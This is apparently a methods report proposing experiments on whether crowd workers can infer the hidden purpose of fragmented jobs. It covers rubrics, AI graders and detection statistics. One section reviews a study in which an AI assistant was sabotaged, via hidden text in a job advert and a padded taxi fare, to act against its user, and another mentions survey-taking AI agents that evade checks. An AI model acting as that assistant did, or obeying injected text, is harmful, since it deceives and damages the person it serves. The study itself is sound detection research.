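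One study tested whether workers' experience of earlier studies affects their answers. A hundred workers answered some well-known puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, along with unfamiliar puzzles of the same structure. Workers who had taken part in more studies did slightly better on the well-known puzzles (a correlation of 0.23) but not on the new ones (0.04), probably because they had seen the well-known ones before. Similarly, an experienced participant given a subtask about a cake might remember from an earlier study that the purpose is a surprise party, rather than infer it. Researchers should therefore write new plans and exclude anyone who took part in a previous round.

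### Teaching novices the relevant facts

Suppose 45% of caterers name the party and only 20% of other workers do. The caterers may also be older, and so have been to more retirement parties. They may earn more elsewhere and take odd jobs out of curiosity, while workers who need the $25 may hurry through. Researchers can adjust for age and income if they measured them, but not for a difference they didn't think of.

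Researchers can get around this problem by randomly assigning novices, before the experiment, to a ten-minute lesson on organising events or an equally long lesson on something irrelevant, such as houseplants. Any difference beyond chance between the two groups in naming the purpose then comes from the lesson. Recruited experts form a third group, to which researchers can't randomly assign people.

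| Group (invented results) | Name the party |
|---|---|
| Novices taught about houseplants | 20% |
| Novices taught about events | 32% |
| Recruited caterers | 45% |

In this example, the lesson raises the rate by 12 points. The remaining 13-point gap between taught novices and caterers could come from years of practice, or from age, income and motive. Everyone should also take the knowledge test, to check that the lesson worked. If taught novices score no better than untaught ones, it failed, and an unchanged rate can't show whether knowledge matters.

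It is hard to teach workers the relevant facts without giving away the subtask's purpose. If workers took a lesson on surprise parties and then ordered a cake, the experiment would mostly measure short-term memory. The lesson should give equal time to all eight candidate purposes (the memorial, the charity quiz and so on), and workers should get it several days earlier as a separate job from a different requester. The staff lunch again shows whether taught workers are using the clues or just thinking of parties because of the lesson.

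This design is also a proposal, and it measures only the effect of teaching workers a few facts. If the lesson had no effect, that would be weak evidence against an effect from years of catering work.

### Technical professionals and a deceptive assistant

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, compared technical professionals with other people on a related problem, noticing when an AI assistant was acting against its user's interests. They built HAT-Lab (the Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), a simulated workplace with working email, CVs and code. They recruited 303 people through Prolific, a site that supplies research participants, and gave each person three of nine tasks to do with an assistant they had sabotaged. In one task, hidden text in a job advertisement made the assistant write "Universität" for "University" in a cover letter. In another, the assistant added $10 to one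 taxi firm's fare so that a rival looked cheaper.

Each person saw one of three warnings, chosen at random. After the tasks, participants said whether they had noticed anything unusual and described what it was. An answer of "unsure" counted as noticing. With the weakest warning, they noticed something 8.6% of the time, and only 2.7% described the attack correctly.

Li and colleagues present the 8.6% as a share of participants, but based on their group sizes, it appears to be 47 of 549 task attempts. Across all three warnings, 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed something in at least one task.

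The professionals did slightly worse than everyone else whichever warning they saw:

| Warning | Technical professionals | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Notice at the start | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Reminder beside each answer | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Alert that interrupts the work | 22.2% | 26.5% |

Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox". They argue that professionals judge the quality of the assistant's output and assume the assistant produced it honestly. That may be true, but these numbers can't establish it. They report no significance test for the comparison, and the gap of about 3 points in the top row has a margin of error of nearly 5 points, even before accounting for each person's three attempts. The safest reading is that technical expertise gave no visible advantage.

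The measure of expertise is also weak. There were 119 professionals, the same as the number of participants who gave their occupation as IT or technical, and most of the tasks had nothing to do with IT. The two tasks about code are a fairer test. In those, the professionals noticed 0.0% and 9.1% of the attacks, compared with 8.1% and 13.5% for everyone else. But those percentages probably come from only a few people, and the researchers gave both code tasks to participants with relevant backgrounds, so some of the non-professionals could presumably code.

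Li and colleagues report no tasks with an honest assistant, which is a bigger gap in the design because it leaves no false-alarm rate. If professionals are less inclined to answer "unsure" in general, they would score lower even if they missed no more manipulations. The order of the questions may also have affected the results. The questionnaire for the cover-letter task revealed the manipulation soon after asking whether people had noticed one. If the other questionnaires did the same, participants already knew about the first manipulation when they answered questions about later tasks.

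Even a flawless version of HAT-Lab would test whether people can spot a sabotaged assistant, not whether they can guess a plan. Its participants knew what their work was for, and something in the output was wrong. In several tasks they could have found the error by checking, for example by looking up the taxi fare. A worker who orders the party cake has no error to find, because the cake is exactly what the requester wants. The worker has to infer the reason for the order from general knowledge, and expertise might well help more with that than with spotting sabotage.

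HAT-Lab suggests measuring distrust alongside knowledge. People who noticed an attack had started with less trust in AI than those who didn't (3.68 against 3.96 on a five-point scale), and more of them had previously heard of or encountered problems with AI (81% against 65%). Li and colleagues also recommend simulated attacks as training, because over 90% of people who noticed one under the two stronger warnings said they would be more careful in future. However, these people were only stating an intention, and they had already noticed an attack without the training. Randomly assigning workers to receive the training, then giving everyone a new task, would show whether it works.

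### Workers who ask a chatbot

A novice who pastes the instructions into a chatbot and asks what the job could be for has something like an expert's help, so a correct guess may be the chatbot's rather than their own. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this partial help from full delegation, in which an AI agent completes the whole study without a person. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an agent that answered surveys coherently and evaded checks, which shows that full delegation is technically possible.

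AI-written answers and AI agents are much more common on some platforms than others. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025 and looked for copied questions, pasted answers and admissions of AI use. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk of giving AI-written answers. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, used five tests to look for AI agents on seven platforms. The failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4% among 211 people who took the survey in person.

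Other researchers think the alarm is exaggerated. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that people getting help with an answer pose a different problem from agents running unattended, and that nobody has shown agents surviving for long on a well-policed platform. Two of the five authors have worked for or advised Prolific. A Prolific-funded study, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 from a thirteenth. Even the optimistic evidence therefore suggests choosing the platform carefully. Mechanical Turk, which many of the older experiments used, is now a poor choice, and Zhang and colleagues note that it stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

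Contamination could distort a detection curve in several ways. Xu and Malkin found that suspected AI answers to one open question covered a median of four themes, against one for other answers. An AI answer about the cake might list a party, a memorial, an exhibition and a quiz, and a grader, human or AI, who accepted any mention of a party would score it as correct. Knowledge tests are vulnerable as well, since all three chatbots that Xu and Malkin tried could answer their comprehension question. (Suspected AI users did worse on it than other people, 67.4% against 90.9%, perhaps because they clicked through the multiple-choice items themselves.)

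Banning chatbots would make the experiment less realistic, because a real worker who wonders about the purpose of an errand can ask one. If chatbots are good at guessing that purpose, they may be one of the more useful safeguards workers have. Researchers should instead control when people can use AI as a tool. AI agents that take the study by themselves should be excluded, since they aren't workers. Where possible, researchers should remove them before random assignment, because removing participants afterwards can leave the groups unequal.

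### Assigning access to AI at random

Workers could use a chatbot while they do the job or when they answer the questions about its purpose, and these uses mean different things. A proposed design randomises both:

| | No chatbot for the questions | Chatbot for the questions |
|---|---|---|
| **No chatbot during the job** | What workers infer unaided | How much AI improves answers on demand |
| **Chatbot during the job** | What workers learn while working with AI | What workers and AI can find out with every chance to ask |

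Researchers should build the chatbot into the job page so that every worker uses the same model and the conversations can be saved. They can then see whether the worker or the chatbot guessed the purpose. For example, a worker might ask "is this a surprise party?", or might ask only how to phrase an email to the bakery and have the chatbot mention a party unprompted. Workers need to know in advance that researchers will read what they type.

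Keeping the other groups from using AI is harder. Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use it, and suspected use fell from 8% to zero, although with groups that small the drop could be due to chance. Rilla and colleagues cite an experiment in which up to 24% of participants used AI after being asked not to. Disabling copy and paste doesn't solve the problem either. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants might still have used AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions. They recommend leaving pasting enabled and recording it.

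Supervised sessions would give a cleaner comparison but would be less realistic. In an in-person pilot, Xu and Malkin randomly assigned 88 students to use a chatbot or not. The students didn't leave for other websites, as online participants do, and some pasted in answers several paragraphs long without shortening them.

Some workers will ignore a chatbot that they have, and others will use one that they aren't supposed to have. Researchers should still compare the groups as chance assigned them, because workers who choose to use AI differ from those who don't. They can then estimate the effect of *using* the chatbot by dividing the difference in naming by the difference in use. Suppose 30% of workers with access name the party and 21% of those without it do, while 65% and 5% of them use AI. Then

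$$\frac{0.30-0.21}{0.65-0.05} = 0.15,$$

so using the chatbot raises the naming rate by about 15 points among workers who use it only when they are given access. This assumes that the offer makes no difference except through use. It might, because a button marked "ask about this job" hints that there is something to ask. A plain label such as "assistant" would help, and so would giving the other groups a calculator in the same place.

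The calculation also depends on an accurate count of who used AI, and covert use is easy to miss. Zhang and colleagues concede that their tests may not catch people who only use AI to help with their own answers. If the researchers missed half of the covert users in the example, true AI use among those without access would be 10%, and the estimate would rise to about 16 points.

The results would apply to people like the participants. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), a survey of the public's use of chatbots, warns that people on Prolific may know generative AI better than most, so other workers might consult a chatbot less often or less skilfully. The same experiment can also vary both teaching and AI access. If taught novices beat untaught ones only when neither group has a chatbot, the chatbot is supplying the facts that the lesson taught, and a platform could give every worker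 those facts without recruiting caterers.

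## Asking workers for their guesses and scoring them

Every design so far relies on workers telling researchers what they think a job was for. But asking workers about a hidden purpose can suggest to them that there is one. Researchers can limit this by starting with questions that don't hint at a hidden purpose. The sequence and scoring rules below are proposals, although psychologists and survey researchers have used most of their parts.

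### Five questions in a fixed order

After the job, each worker answers five questions, each on its own page:

| Question | What it measures | What it may suggest to the worker |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is there anything you'd like to tell us about this job? | Suspicions that workers volunteer | Almost nothing |
| 2. What do you think this job was for? | Naming | The purpose may not be obvious |
| 3. While you were doing the job, did you think it had a purpose other than the one you were given? If so, what was it, and when did you first think of it? | Noticing | There was another purpose |
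| 4. Which of these eight purposes is the most likely? | Recognising the purpose on a list | It could be a surprise party |
| 5. Please divide 100 points among the eight purposes to show how likely each one is. | Certainty | Every purpose on the list deserves some thought |

A worker who writes "is this for a surprise party?" in answer to the first question gives the best evidence of a spontaneous guess. An empty comment box is very little evidence that the worker made no guess, since most respondents in Chandler and Kapelner's experiment left theirs blank.

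The open question has to come before the question about another purpose because a worker who has just read "a purpose other than the one you were given" will try to think of one. The open question can also prompt a first guess, so the third question specifies "while you were doing the job". Some workers will still misremember and report a suspicion they formed while answering the questions. Workers assigned the matched control plan, an announced staff lunch, answer the same questions, so researchers can see how often people claim a suspicion when nothing was hidden.

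The list of eight purposes should come after the written guesses because it includes the true purpose. The software should save each page when the worker leaves it and prevent them from going back. In Laney and colleagues' study, most of the students who picked the true purpose from the list had not written it down earlier. If they could have gone back, some would probably have added it, and the written guesses would have partly measured recognition. The list should also be in a random order for each worker, since some people pick whatever is near the top.

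*Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) includes an experiment that used this order. Participants described images to a chatbot that replaced some of their words with synonyms. They then answered an open question about whether they had noticed anything about the chatbot's language. They chose between pairs of words only after that, so that the pairs couldn't influence their answers. The researchers counted participants as aware if they named one of the synonym pairs or said that the chatbot had swapped their word for another. The open question was itself a hint because it mentioned language, and a question like "What do you think this job was for?" gives away less.

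These five questions should come before any others, such as whether the worker believed the cover story, remembers the back door or had heard about the job from someone. In the sequential design, where workers guess after every job, they should answer only the second question each time and see the others after the eighth job.

### Whether workers admit what they know

Workers may also guess the purpose without saying so. In *The good-subject effect* (2008), an accomplice told 100 participants what the experiment was supposedly about before it began. The participants tended to behave in ways that confirmed what they had heard, but the results suggested that asking participants afterwards may not reveal such knowledge.

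Psychologists later ran a similar test in which an accomplice told 69 students that the personality feedback they were about to get was fake. The students then read that honest answers mattered for the research and answered questions alone at a computer. Only 36 of the 69 clearly showed that they knew about the deception. Some of the others may not have listened to the accomplice or believed them, but many probably chose not to mention it. In a separate survey about imaginary cases, 44% of students said that worry about ruining the study would influence whether they spoke up, and 39% said the same about losing their course credit or payment.

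Crowd workers have more reason to worry about payment, since requesters on some platforms can reject their work. Researchers should therefore pay workers before asking about the job and tell them that their answers can't affect the payment. Written questions also seem better than an interview. In an earlier experiment by the same psychologists, students who answered on a computer revealed slightly more than those who answered an experimenter in person.

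Psychologists call such questions *suspicion probes* and disagree about whether to trust them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Does Psychology Need More Effective Suspicion Probes?* describes the dispute. *Suspicion About Suspicion Probes* (Barrett, Neuberg and Luce, 2023) reviewed 1,130 studies published in a leading social psychology journal between 2000 and 2022. Three quarters reported some deception, but only 12% reported using probes, and just 30% of those discussed how they had scored the answers. Barrett and colleagues want journals to require these details and researchers to develop tested probes.

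Chester, a psychologist at Virginia Commonwealth University, argues that researchers should stop using probes to decide whose data to exclude until somebody has shown that the probes measure suspicion, though he accepts them in pilot studies. He also warns that excluding suspicious people could remove members of groups that scientists have exploited, who have good reason to be suspicious.

Exclusion isn't a problem for a study of hidden purposes, because suspicion is one of the outcomes and nobody should be excluded for reporting it. But the lack of validation matters even more than usual, because a poor probe would spoil the main result. Social psychologists use the probe only as a check on an experiment about something else.

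Chester's other concern is that a question about suspicion could make participants reinterpret the whole study. *No evidence that post-experiment beliefs about deception cause participants to overreport suspicion* tested a strong version of this. In two experiments, researchers admitted to some participants that they had used deception, then asked about suspicion. The admission didn't make participants report more suspicion, and what they suspected didn't reflect what the researchers had admitted. This is fairly reassuring about the third question, but it doesn't show that the list is harmless, because a list gives workers specific answers they can adopt.

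Researchers could validate their questions by revealing the purpose to some workers. When these workers phone the bakery, the researcher who answers could say, "Oh, is this for the retirement surprise?" If 80 out of 100 such workers then write about the party, the open question misses about a fifth of those who know. If 24% of workers in the main experiment name the purpose, that would suggest about 30% (0.24/0.80) guessed it. This correction may be too small, because a worker who only has a hunch is probably less willing to write it down than one who heard it from the bakery.

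### Feeling sure and being right

It would be quicker to ask workers whether they knew the subtask's purpose. *The Perceived Awareness of the Research Hypothesis Scale* (Rubin, 2016) describes a four-item questionnaire in which participants rate statements such as "I knew what the researchers were investigating in this research" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Rubin surveyed published studies that used the scale and found good internal reliability, meaning that people's answers to the four items tend to agree with one another. He also found that participants generally don't feel very aware of the hypothesis.

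The scale measures *perceived* awareness, so a participant who is confidently wrong can agree strongly with all four items. The problem is worse for a paid job with a cover story. If researchers changed the item to "I knew what this job was for", a worker who fully believed in the staff lunch and a worker who had worked out the party would both give it a 7. The scale is therefore useful for measuring confidence alongside a written guess, but it can't replace the guess.

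Lambdin and Shaffer (2009), in *Are within-subjects designs transparent?*, measured how far people's confidence in their guesses can differ from their accuracy. They gave 72 psychology students the materials of three well-known studies and asked what the researcher hoped to find. In one, the custody study, people decide which of two parents should be awarded custody of a child, and then which should be denied it. The hypothesis was that many would pick the same parent both times, because one parent had both stronger good points and stronger bad points than the other. The disease study describes the same outcomes as lives saved or as lives lost. The marble study presents the same lottery in two ways, one of which hides that the lottery is the better choice.

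Before they started, the students read a short explanation of what a hypothesis is and practised on an invented experiment that Lambdin and Shaffer had made as obvious as possible. In it, a stranger sells raffle tickets either with or without first giving away a free drink. The students also rated how transparent each study was, as did 46 members of a society for research on judgment and decision making.

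| Study | Students who guessed the hypothesis | Students who called it completely transparent | Specialists who called it completely transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raffle tickets (practice) | 88% | 36% | Not asked |
| Disease | 32% | 25% | 17% |
| Custody | 7% | 25% | 54% |
| Marbles | 3% | 17% | 4% |

More than half of the specialists thought the custody study's purpose was completely obvious, but only about five of the 72 students guessed it. The scoring was lenient. For the custody study, students only had to mention that the wording might affect the answers. One very confident student called the disease study completely transparent but wrongly guessed that it was about how many people would die.

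These percentages don't predict how many workers would name a party. Workers don't know there is anything to guess, which should make naming a party harder, but a party is a much more familiar idea than an effect of wording. The specialists' mistake is more relevant, because people who know the answer find clues obvious. The researchers who wrote the party jobs therefore shouldn't decide how revealing those jobs are.

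On average, the students were most confident about the raffle tickets, then the disease, the custody case and the marbles, and their accuracy followed the same order. Average confidence may therefore help researchers rank jobs by how accurately workers guess their purpose, even though it is a poor guide to whether a particular worker is right.

### Paying for correct guesses

A bonus for correct guesses gives workers a reason to think hard and to write down what they suspect. But if they hear before the job that they can earn $1 by working out its purpose, they will search the instructions for clues. Their answers then show what people can infer when they try, rather than what they notice while doing a task such as ordering a cake.

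In the experiment with the fake personality feedback, students who could earn extra course credit for stating the study's purpose showed more awareness of the deception. But they were less likely to admit that somebody had told them about it, perhaps because they feared losing the credit. Paid workers who are offered a bonus for their guesses could likewise hide that other workers had told them the purpose.

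The main experiment should offer no bonus for the first three questions. After workers lock in those answers, the experimenters can tell them that accurate answers to the last two will earn a bonus. No one should be paid for answering "yes" to the question about another purpose, because nearly everyone would then say yes.

Researchers could tell a separate, randomly chosen group about the bonus before the job starts. If 12% of ordinary workers and 35% of this group name the party, then most of the people who could work it out don't do so unprompted, and a platform might achieve a lot by reminding workers to think about what a job is for. If the rates are 12% and 14%, the clues are too weak for a reminder to help much.

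Bonuses also encourage workers to ask a chatbot or to hedge by listing several purposes. Researchers should ask for one best guess on the form and tell workers that only the first purpose they list counts.

### Scoring the retirement party

Written guesses need a rubric, which is a set of scoring rules with examples, and researchers should fix it before they see any of the data. The party's could have four scores:

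| Score | What the answer contains | Sample answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A surprise party for someone who is retiring or leaving | "someone's retiring and she's not supposed to know about the do" |
| 2 | A retirement or leaving party, with no mention of a surprise | "Leaving party. 35 years by the look of the cake!" |
| 1 | Any other celebration | "surprise birthday for somebody turning 35?" |
| 0 | Anything else, including the stated reason | "to see if I'd really phone the bakery, is this a psychology thing" |

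A score of 2 or 3 counts as naming the purpose. The third worker noticed the secrecy but got the occasion wrong, so the answer scores 1 even though it includes the word "surprise". The fourth worker guessed only that the job belongs to a study, so that answer scores 0 and is counted separately.

The naming rate can depend heavily on the cut-off. Suppose 100 answers include ten 3s, fifteen 2s, twenty-five 1s and fifty 0s. The naming rate is 10% if only a 3 counts, 25% if a 2 is enough, and 50% if any celebration counts. Researchers who choose the cut-off after seeing the scores could pick the rate that suits them. Researchers should publish the number of answers at each score as well as the naming rate, so that readers can apply a different cut-off.

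Two raters should score every answer independently. They see the answers from the party and the staff lunch shuffled together, without the job, the cover story or the number of fragments. Otherwise a rater who knows that a worker did all eight jobs may be generous with a vague answer. The blinding can't be perfect, because an answer that mentions 35 years obviously comes from the party plan. The raters should practise on answers from a pilot study, and a third person can settle disagreements.

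### Measuring agreement between raters

The percentage of answers on which two raters agree can be misleading when few workers name the party. Suppose each rater marks 10 of 200 answers as correct, but only 3 of those are the same answers. The raters agree on 186 of the 200 answers, or 93%, even though each rejected 7 of the 10 answers that the other marked as correct.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by luck. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

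$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Each rater marks 5% of the answers as correct, so by chance they would both say "correct" $0.05^2$ of the time and both say "incorrect" $0.95^2$ of the time. That gives $p_e = 0.905$ and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.93 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx 0.26.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each rater had marked half of the answers as correct and they still agreed on 93%, kappa would be 0.86. *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026) reports 93% agreement but a kappa of only 0.20 for one theme coded under one set of instructions.

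Researchers can use *quadratic weighted kappa* for the full scores from 0 to 3. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a 3 against a 0 counts nine times as much as a 3 against a 2. According to *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026), people who run automated scoring systems generally consider values above 0.70 acceptable and values above 0.80 strong.

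However, kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly every answer gets the same score, because a few disagreements then lower it sharply. For this reason, *Exposía* (2026), a study of how people and AI models assess academic writing, reports weighted agreement without correcting for chance. With one fragment per worker, most answers about the party will score 0, so researchers should publish the full table of both raters' scores along with kappa. They could also add some high-scoring pilot answers to the practice set to check that the raters can recognise them.

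### AI graders

In the sequential design, 400 workers would produce 3,200 guesses. Two people who each spend half a minute on a guess would need about 27 hours each to score them all. An AI model could do it in minutes. Recent evidence suggests that a good model with a good rubric comes close to human raters, but usually agrees with people somewhat less than they agree with each other.

In *BLUEX v2* (2026), two people and an AI grader marked 200 rubric items from answers to Brazilian university entrance exams. Kappa was 0.82 between the two people, and the AI grader's kappa was 0.69 with one and 0.64 with the other. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) compared people with OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, on the quality of feedback. Kappa was generally about 0.1 lower between the model and a person than between two people, although the people had practised together and the model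 had only read the rubric. GPT-5.4, a newer model, did better in *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (2026), where it and five human coders sorted 903 survey answers into categories of their own making. On an index where 0 is chance and 1 means identical groupings, agreement was 0.61 between the model and the humans and 0.68 among the humans.

The direction of an AI grader's errors matters as well as their number. The grader in *BLUEX v2* mostly erred by accepting answers that the people had rejected. That is tolerable when the aim is to rank AI models, but it would make workers look more perceptive than they are. Suppose a grader accepts 95% of the right answers and also 5% of the wrong ones. If 10% of workers really named the party, the grader would report

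$$0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.90 \times 0.05 = 14\%.$$

If 40% of workers really guessed the purpose, lenient scoring would raise the figure only to 41%. Leniency therefore inflates the estimate most when few workers guess correctly, as with a single boring subtask.

Researchers can correct for this if people also score a random sample of the answers. In the example, subtracting the 5% from the reported rate and dividing by the difference between 95% and 5% gives the true 10%. The sample has to be random because the answers that people find hard are not always the ones that AI models get wrong. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combined 890 results on the scoring of schoolchildren's short answers and found no sign that models did worse on questions that human experts found harder to score. Some of the easiest questions for people were among the hardest for models. All the results came from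 the same ten questions, and many came from older models, so the size of the gap may not apply to current models.

*AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) tested three models on German survey answers and found that the models had trouble with replies such as "don't know" and "xxx", which human coders had classified as giving no reason. Workers will write many replies like these. A simple program can score blank answers as 0, and people can check the other very short ones.

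Hardy also shows that irrelevant details can change a grader's score. ChatGPT gave the same child's essay 1 point out of 2 when the prompt described the student as white and 0 when it described the student as Black. This was a single demonstration, but it is a good reason to give the grader only the answer and the rubric, not the worker's profile, the plan or the experimental group. Most of the effort should go into the rubric. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, concludes that a task-specific rubric does more than anything else to bring automatic and human grades together.

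Agreement with people may not be the right goal. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had three trained people and five AI models label 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI tool, using 72 categories. Each message received two categories on average. The researchers divided the number of categories that both coders chose by the number that either chose. This overlap averaged 0.52 between two people and 0.30 between a person and a model, which would normally count against the models.

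Liu and colleagues then showed pairs of these codings to an education researcher who didn't know where they came from. When the researcher preferred one coding in a pair made by a person and a model, it was the person's 51.5% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The choice of model mattered more, with Claude Opus 4.8 winning 58.8% of its comparisons with people and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 winning 37.3%. The people had sometimes agreed on a reading that the researcher considered too narrow.

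That study relied on one expert, and another might have agreed with the people. The party is also an easier case, since it has a right answer and the raters only have to decide whether a worker gave it. But raters could still share a mistake, for example by deciding during practice that "a send-off" isn't a leaving party. Researchers could ask someone who wasn't at the practice session to judge a sample of the disagreements between people and the AI grader without knowing which score was the AI's.

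Running several AI graders doesn't remove the need for human scores. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) used three models to code 756 student responses and accepted the 59% on which all three gave identical codes. It stresses that agreement between models shows the coding is reliable, not that it matches human judgement. The best arrangement for the party is to have two people score every answer that decides the primary outcome. An AI grader can score those answers too as an extra check, and can score the thousands of intermediate guesses in a sequential design, with people scoring a random few hundred of them.

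### Correcting for lucky choices

Some workers who choose the party from the list of eight will have picked it at random. If a worker either knows the purpose or guesses blindly, and a share $g$ of blind guesses land on the party, then the share $k$ who know it is

$$k = \frac{p - g}{1 - g},$$

where $p$ is the share who choose it. Suppose 40% of workers choose the party. With eight equally attractive options, $g$ is 12.5% and $k$ is about 31%. If surprise parties are a popular guess and $g$ is really 20%, then $k$ falls to 25%.

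The workers on the staff lunch provide one estimate of $g$, but it may be too low because the lunch is also on the list, and workers who recognise it won't choose the party. The group that saw only the list and a sentence about an errand provides another estimate, and researchers need that group for the norming anyway. It makes sense to report $k$ under both estimates. In the open question, hardly anyone will write "surprise retirement party" by luck, so the correction there should be small. Researchers can check this in the lunch workers' written answers.

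The formula counts each worker as either knowing the purpose or knowing nothing about it. A worker who has narrowed the list down to the party and the memorial is in between, and the points in the fifth question describe such workers better.

### Separating detection from general suspicion

Noticing needs a different correction, because people differ in how much suspicion they need before they will report it. In *signal detection theory*, each worker has a level of suspicion and reports it if it passes a threshold. $d'$ ("d-prime") is the average amount by which the hidden purpose raises suspicion, measured in standard deviations.

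The *hit rate* $H$ is the share of party workers who report another purpose, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of lunch workers who do. If suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Suppose 40% of party workers report another purpose. If 25% of lunch workers do too,

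$$d' = -0.25 - (-0.67) = 0.42,$$

so the workers can barely tell the two plans apart. If only 5% of lunch workers do,

$$d' = -0.25 - (-1.64) = 1.39,$$

which is a substantial ability to detect the party from the same hit rate of 40%.

Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate is simpler, but the result changes with the workers' threshold for reporting a suspicion. In the second case, the difference is 35 points. If a more leading question lowered everyone's threshold, so that false alarms rose from 5% to 25% while $d'$ stayed at 1.39, the hit rate would rise to about 76% and the difference to 51 points. The workers would look better at detecting the party, although only their willingness to report a suspicion had changed.

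Each worker sees only one plan, so researchers must calculate $d'$ from group rates. Workers have different thresholds, and pooling them usually makes $d'$ somewhat too low. The estimate is also imprecise in small groups. With 100 workers on each plan, the margin of error is about 0.36 for the $d'$ of 0.42 and about 0.48 for the $d'$ of 1.39. If no lunch worker reports anything, $d'$ can't be calculated because $z(0)$ is undefined. The usual fix is to add half a report to each group's count and one worker to its total, which turns 0 out of 100 into 0.5 out of 101.

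### Scoring the probabilities

The fifth question asks for probabilities, and a bonus for it needs a formula that doesn't reward exaggeration. The obvious formula, paying a cent for every point on the true purpose, rewards workers for claiming more certainty than they have. Consider a worker who thinks there is a 60% chance of a party and a 40% chance of a memorial. An honest answer earns 60 cents if it is a party and 40 cents if it is a memorial, or 52 cents on average by the worker's own estimate. Putting all 100 points on the party earns 60 cents on average.

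A *proper scoring rule* is one under which people expect to do best by reporting what they really believe. The *Brier score* is the best-known example. If $q_i$ is the share of points on purpose $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 for the true purpose and 0 for the others, the penalty is

$$B = \sum_{i=1}^{8} (q_i - o_i)^2.$$

The Brier score is a penalty that runs from 0 for a worker who is certain and right to 2 for one who is certain and wrong. A worker who thinks the party is 60% likely and the memorial 40% likely expects a penalty of 0.48 for reporting those odds and 0.80 for putting everything on the party. The penalty grows with the square of the error, so the occasional large mistake outweighs the gains from exaggerating.

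A bonus of $1 minus 50 cents for each unit of penalty would work out like this for workers on the party plan:

| Points | Penalty | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5 on every purpose | 0.88 | $0.56 |
| 50 on the party, the rest spread evenly | 0.29 | $0.86 |
| 10 on the party, 90 on the memorial | 1.62 | $0.19 |

Few workers will want to study the formula. It's enough to tell them truthfully that they can expect to earn the most by giving their honest opinion, and to offer the details to anyone who asks. Workers who dislike risk may still spread the points too evenly, since that guarantees a middling payment. Researchers can reduce this problem by offering a chance to win a fixed prize instead, with a better chance for workers who have a smaller penalty.

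The *logarithmic score*, the logarithm of the share a worker puts on the true purpose, is also proper. It fits the norming, where going from 12.5% to 50% on the party counted as 2 bits of evidence. But a worker who gives the party no points gets an infinitely bad score, and plenty of people will leave a purpose at zero without meaning it is impossible. The Brier score is therefore better for payment.

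Probabilities also let researchers check whether workers' certainty is justified. If workers are well calibrated, about 70% of the purposes to which they give 70 points should be true. Researchers can't test this with the surprise party alone, because every worker who gives it 70 points is right. They have to pool answers from all their plans and the matched controls, so that some workers who give a surprise party 70 points are wrong because their subtask comes from an announced staff lunch.

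## Fitting detection curves and choosing the sample size

Once raters have scored the guesses, researchers know what share of each group named the party. A fitted curve summarises those shares in a few numbers, making it easier to compare cover stories or groups of workers. Psychologists use such curves to study the senses and toxicologists use them to study poisons, but nobody seems to have fitted one to guesses about hidden purposes. The designs and sample sizes below are therefore proposals based on tested methods.

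### A curve with four parameters

A common formula for an S-shaped curve is

$$P(x) = g + \frac{1-g-m}{1+e^{-b(x-a)}}.$$

$P(x)$ is the probability that a worker who does $x$ fragments names the hidden purpose. The floor, $g$, is the share of workers who would guess a surprise party whatever they saw. The ceiling is $1-m$, where $m$ is the share who would never guess it. The midpoint, $a$, sets where the curve rises, and the slope, $b$, sets how steeply it rises.

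Suppose that $g = 0.05$, $m = 0.10$, $a = 4$ and $b = 1$. For one fragment,

$$P(1) = 0.05 + \frac{0.85}{1+e^{3}} \approx 0.09,$$

so about 9% of workers name the party. The same calculation gives 47.5% for four fragments and 88% for eight.

At the midpoint, $x = a$, detection is halfway between the curve's floor and its ceiling, which isn't necessarily 50%. For this curve, with a floor of 5% and a ceiling of 90%, it is 47.5%. The curve reaches 50% at 4.1 fragments, so the difference hardly matters. But if 40% of workers never guess, detection at the midpoint is only 32.5%, and the curve doesn't reach 50% until about 5.5 fragments, while if 55% never guess, it doesn't reach 50% at any number of fragments.

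Researchers who study perception usually call a parameter like $a$ the *threshold*, but they define it in several ways. *Spectral-temporal processing of naturalistic sounds in monkeys and humans* uses the point midway between floor and ceiling, as above. *Hierarchical Bayesian modeling of interoceptive psychophysics* (Courtin, Ehmsen and colleagues, 2026) considers three curves for how people judge their own heartbeat and breathing. If nobody answers carelessly, the threshold is the 50% point on one curve, the 63% point on another and roughly the 80% point on the third. A study of hidden purposes should therefore report both $a$ and the number of fragments needed to reach a given detection rate, such as 50%.

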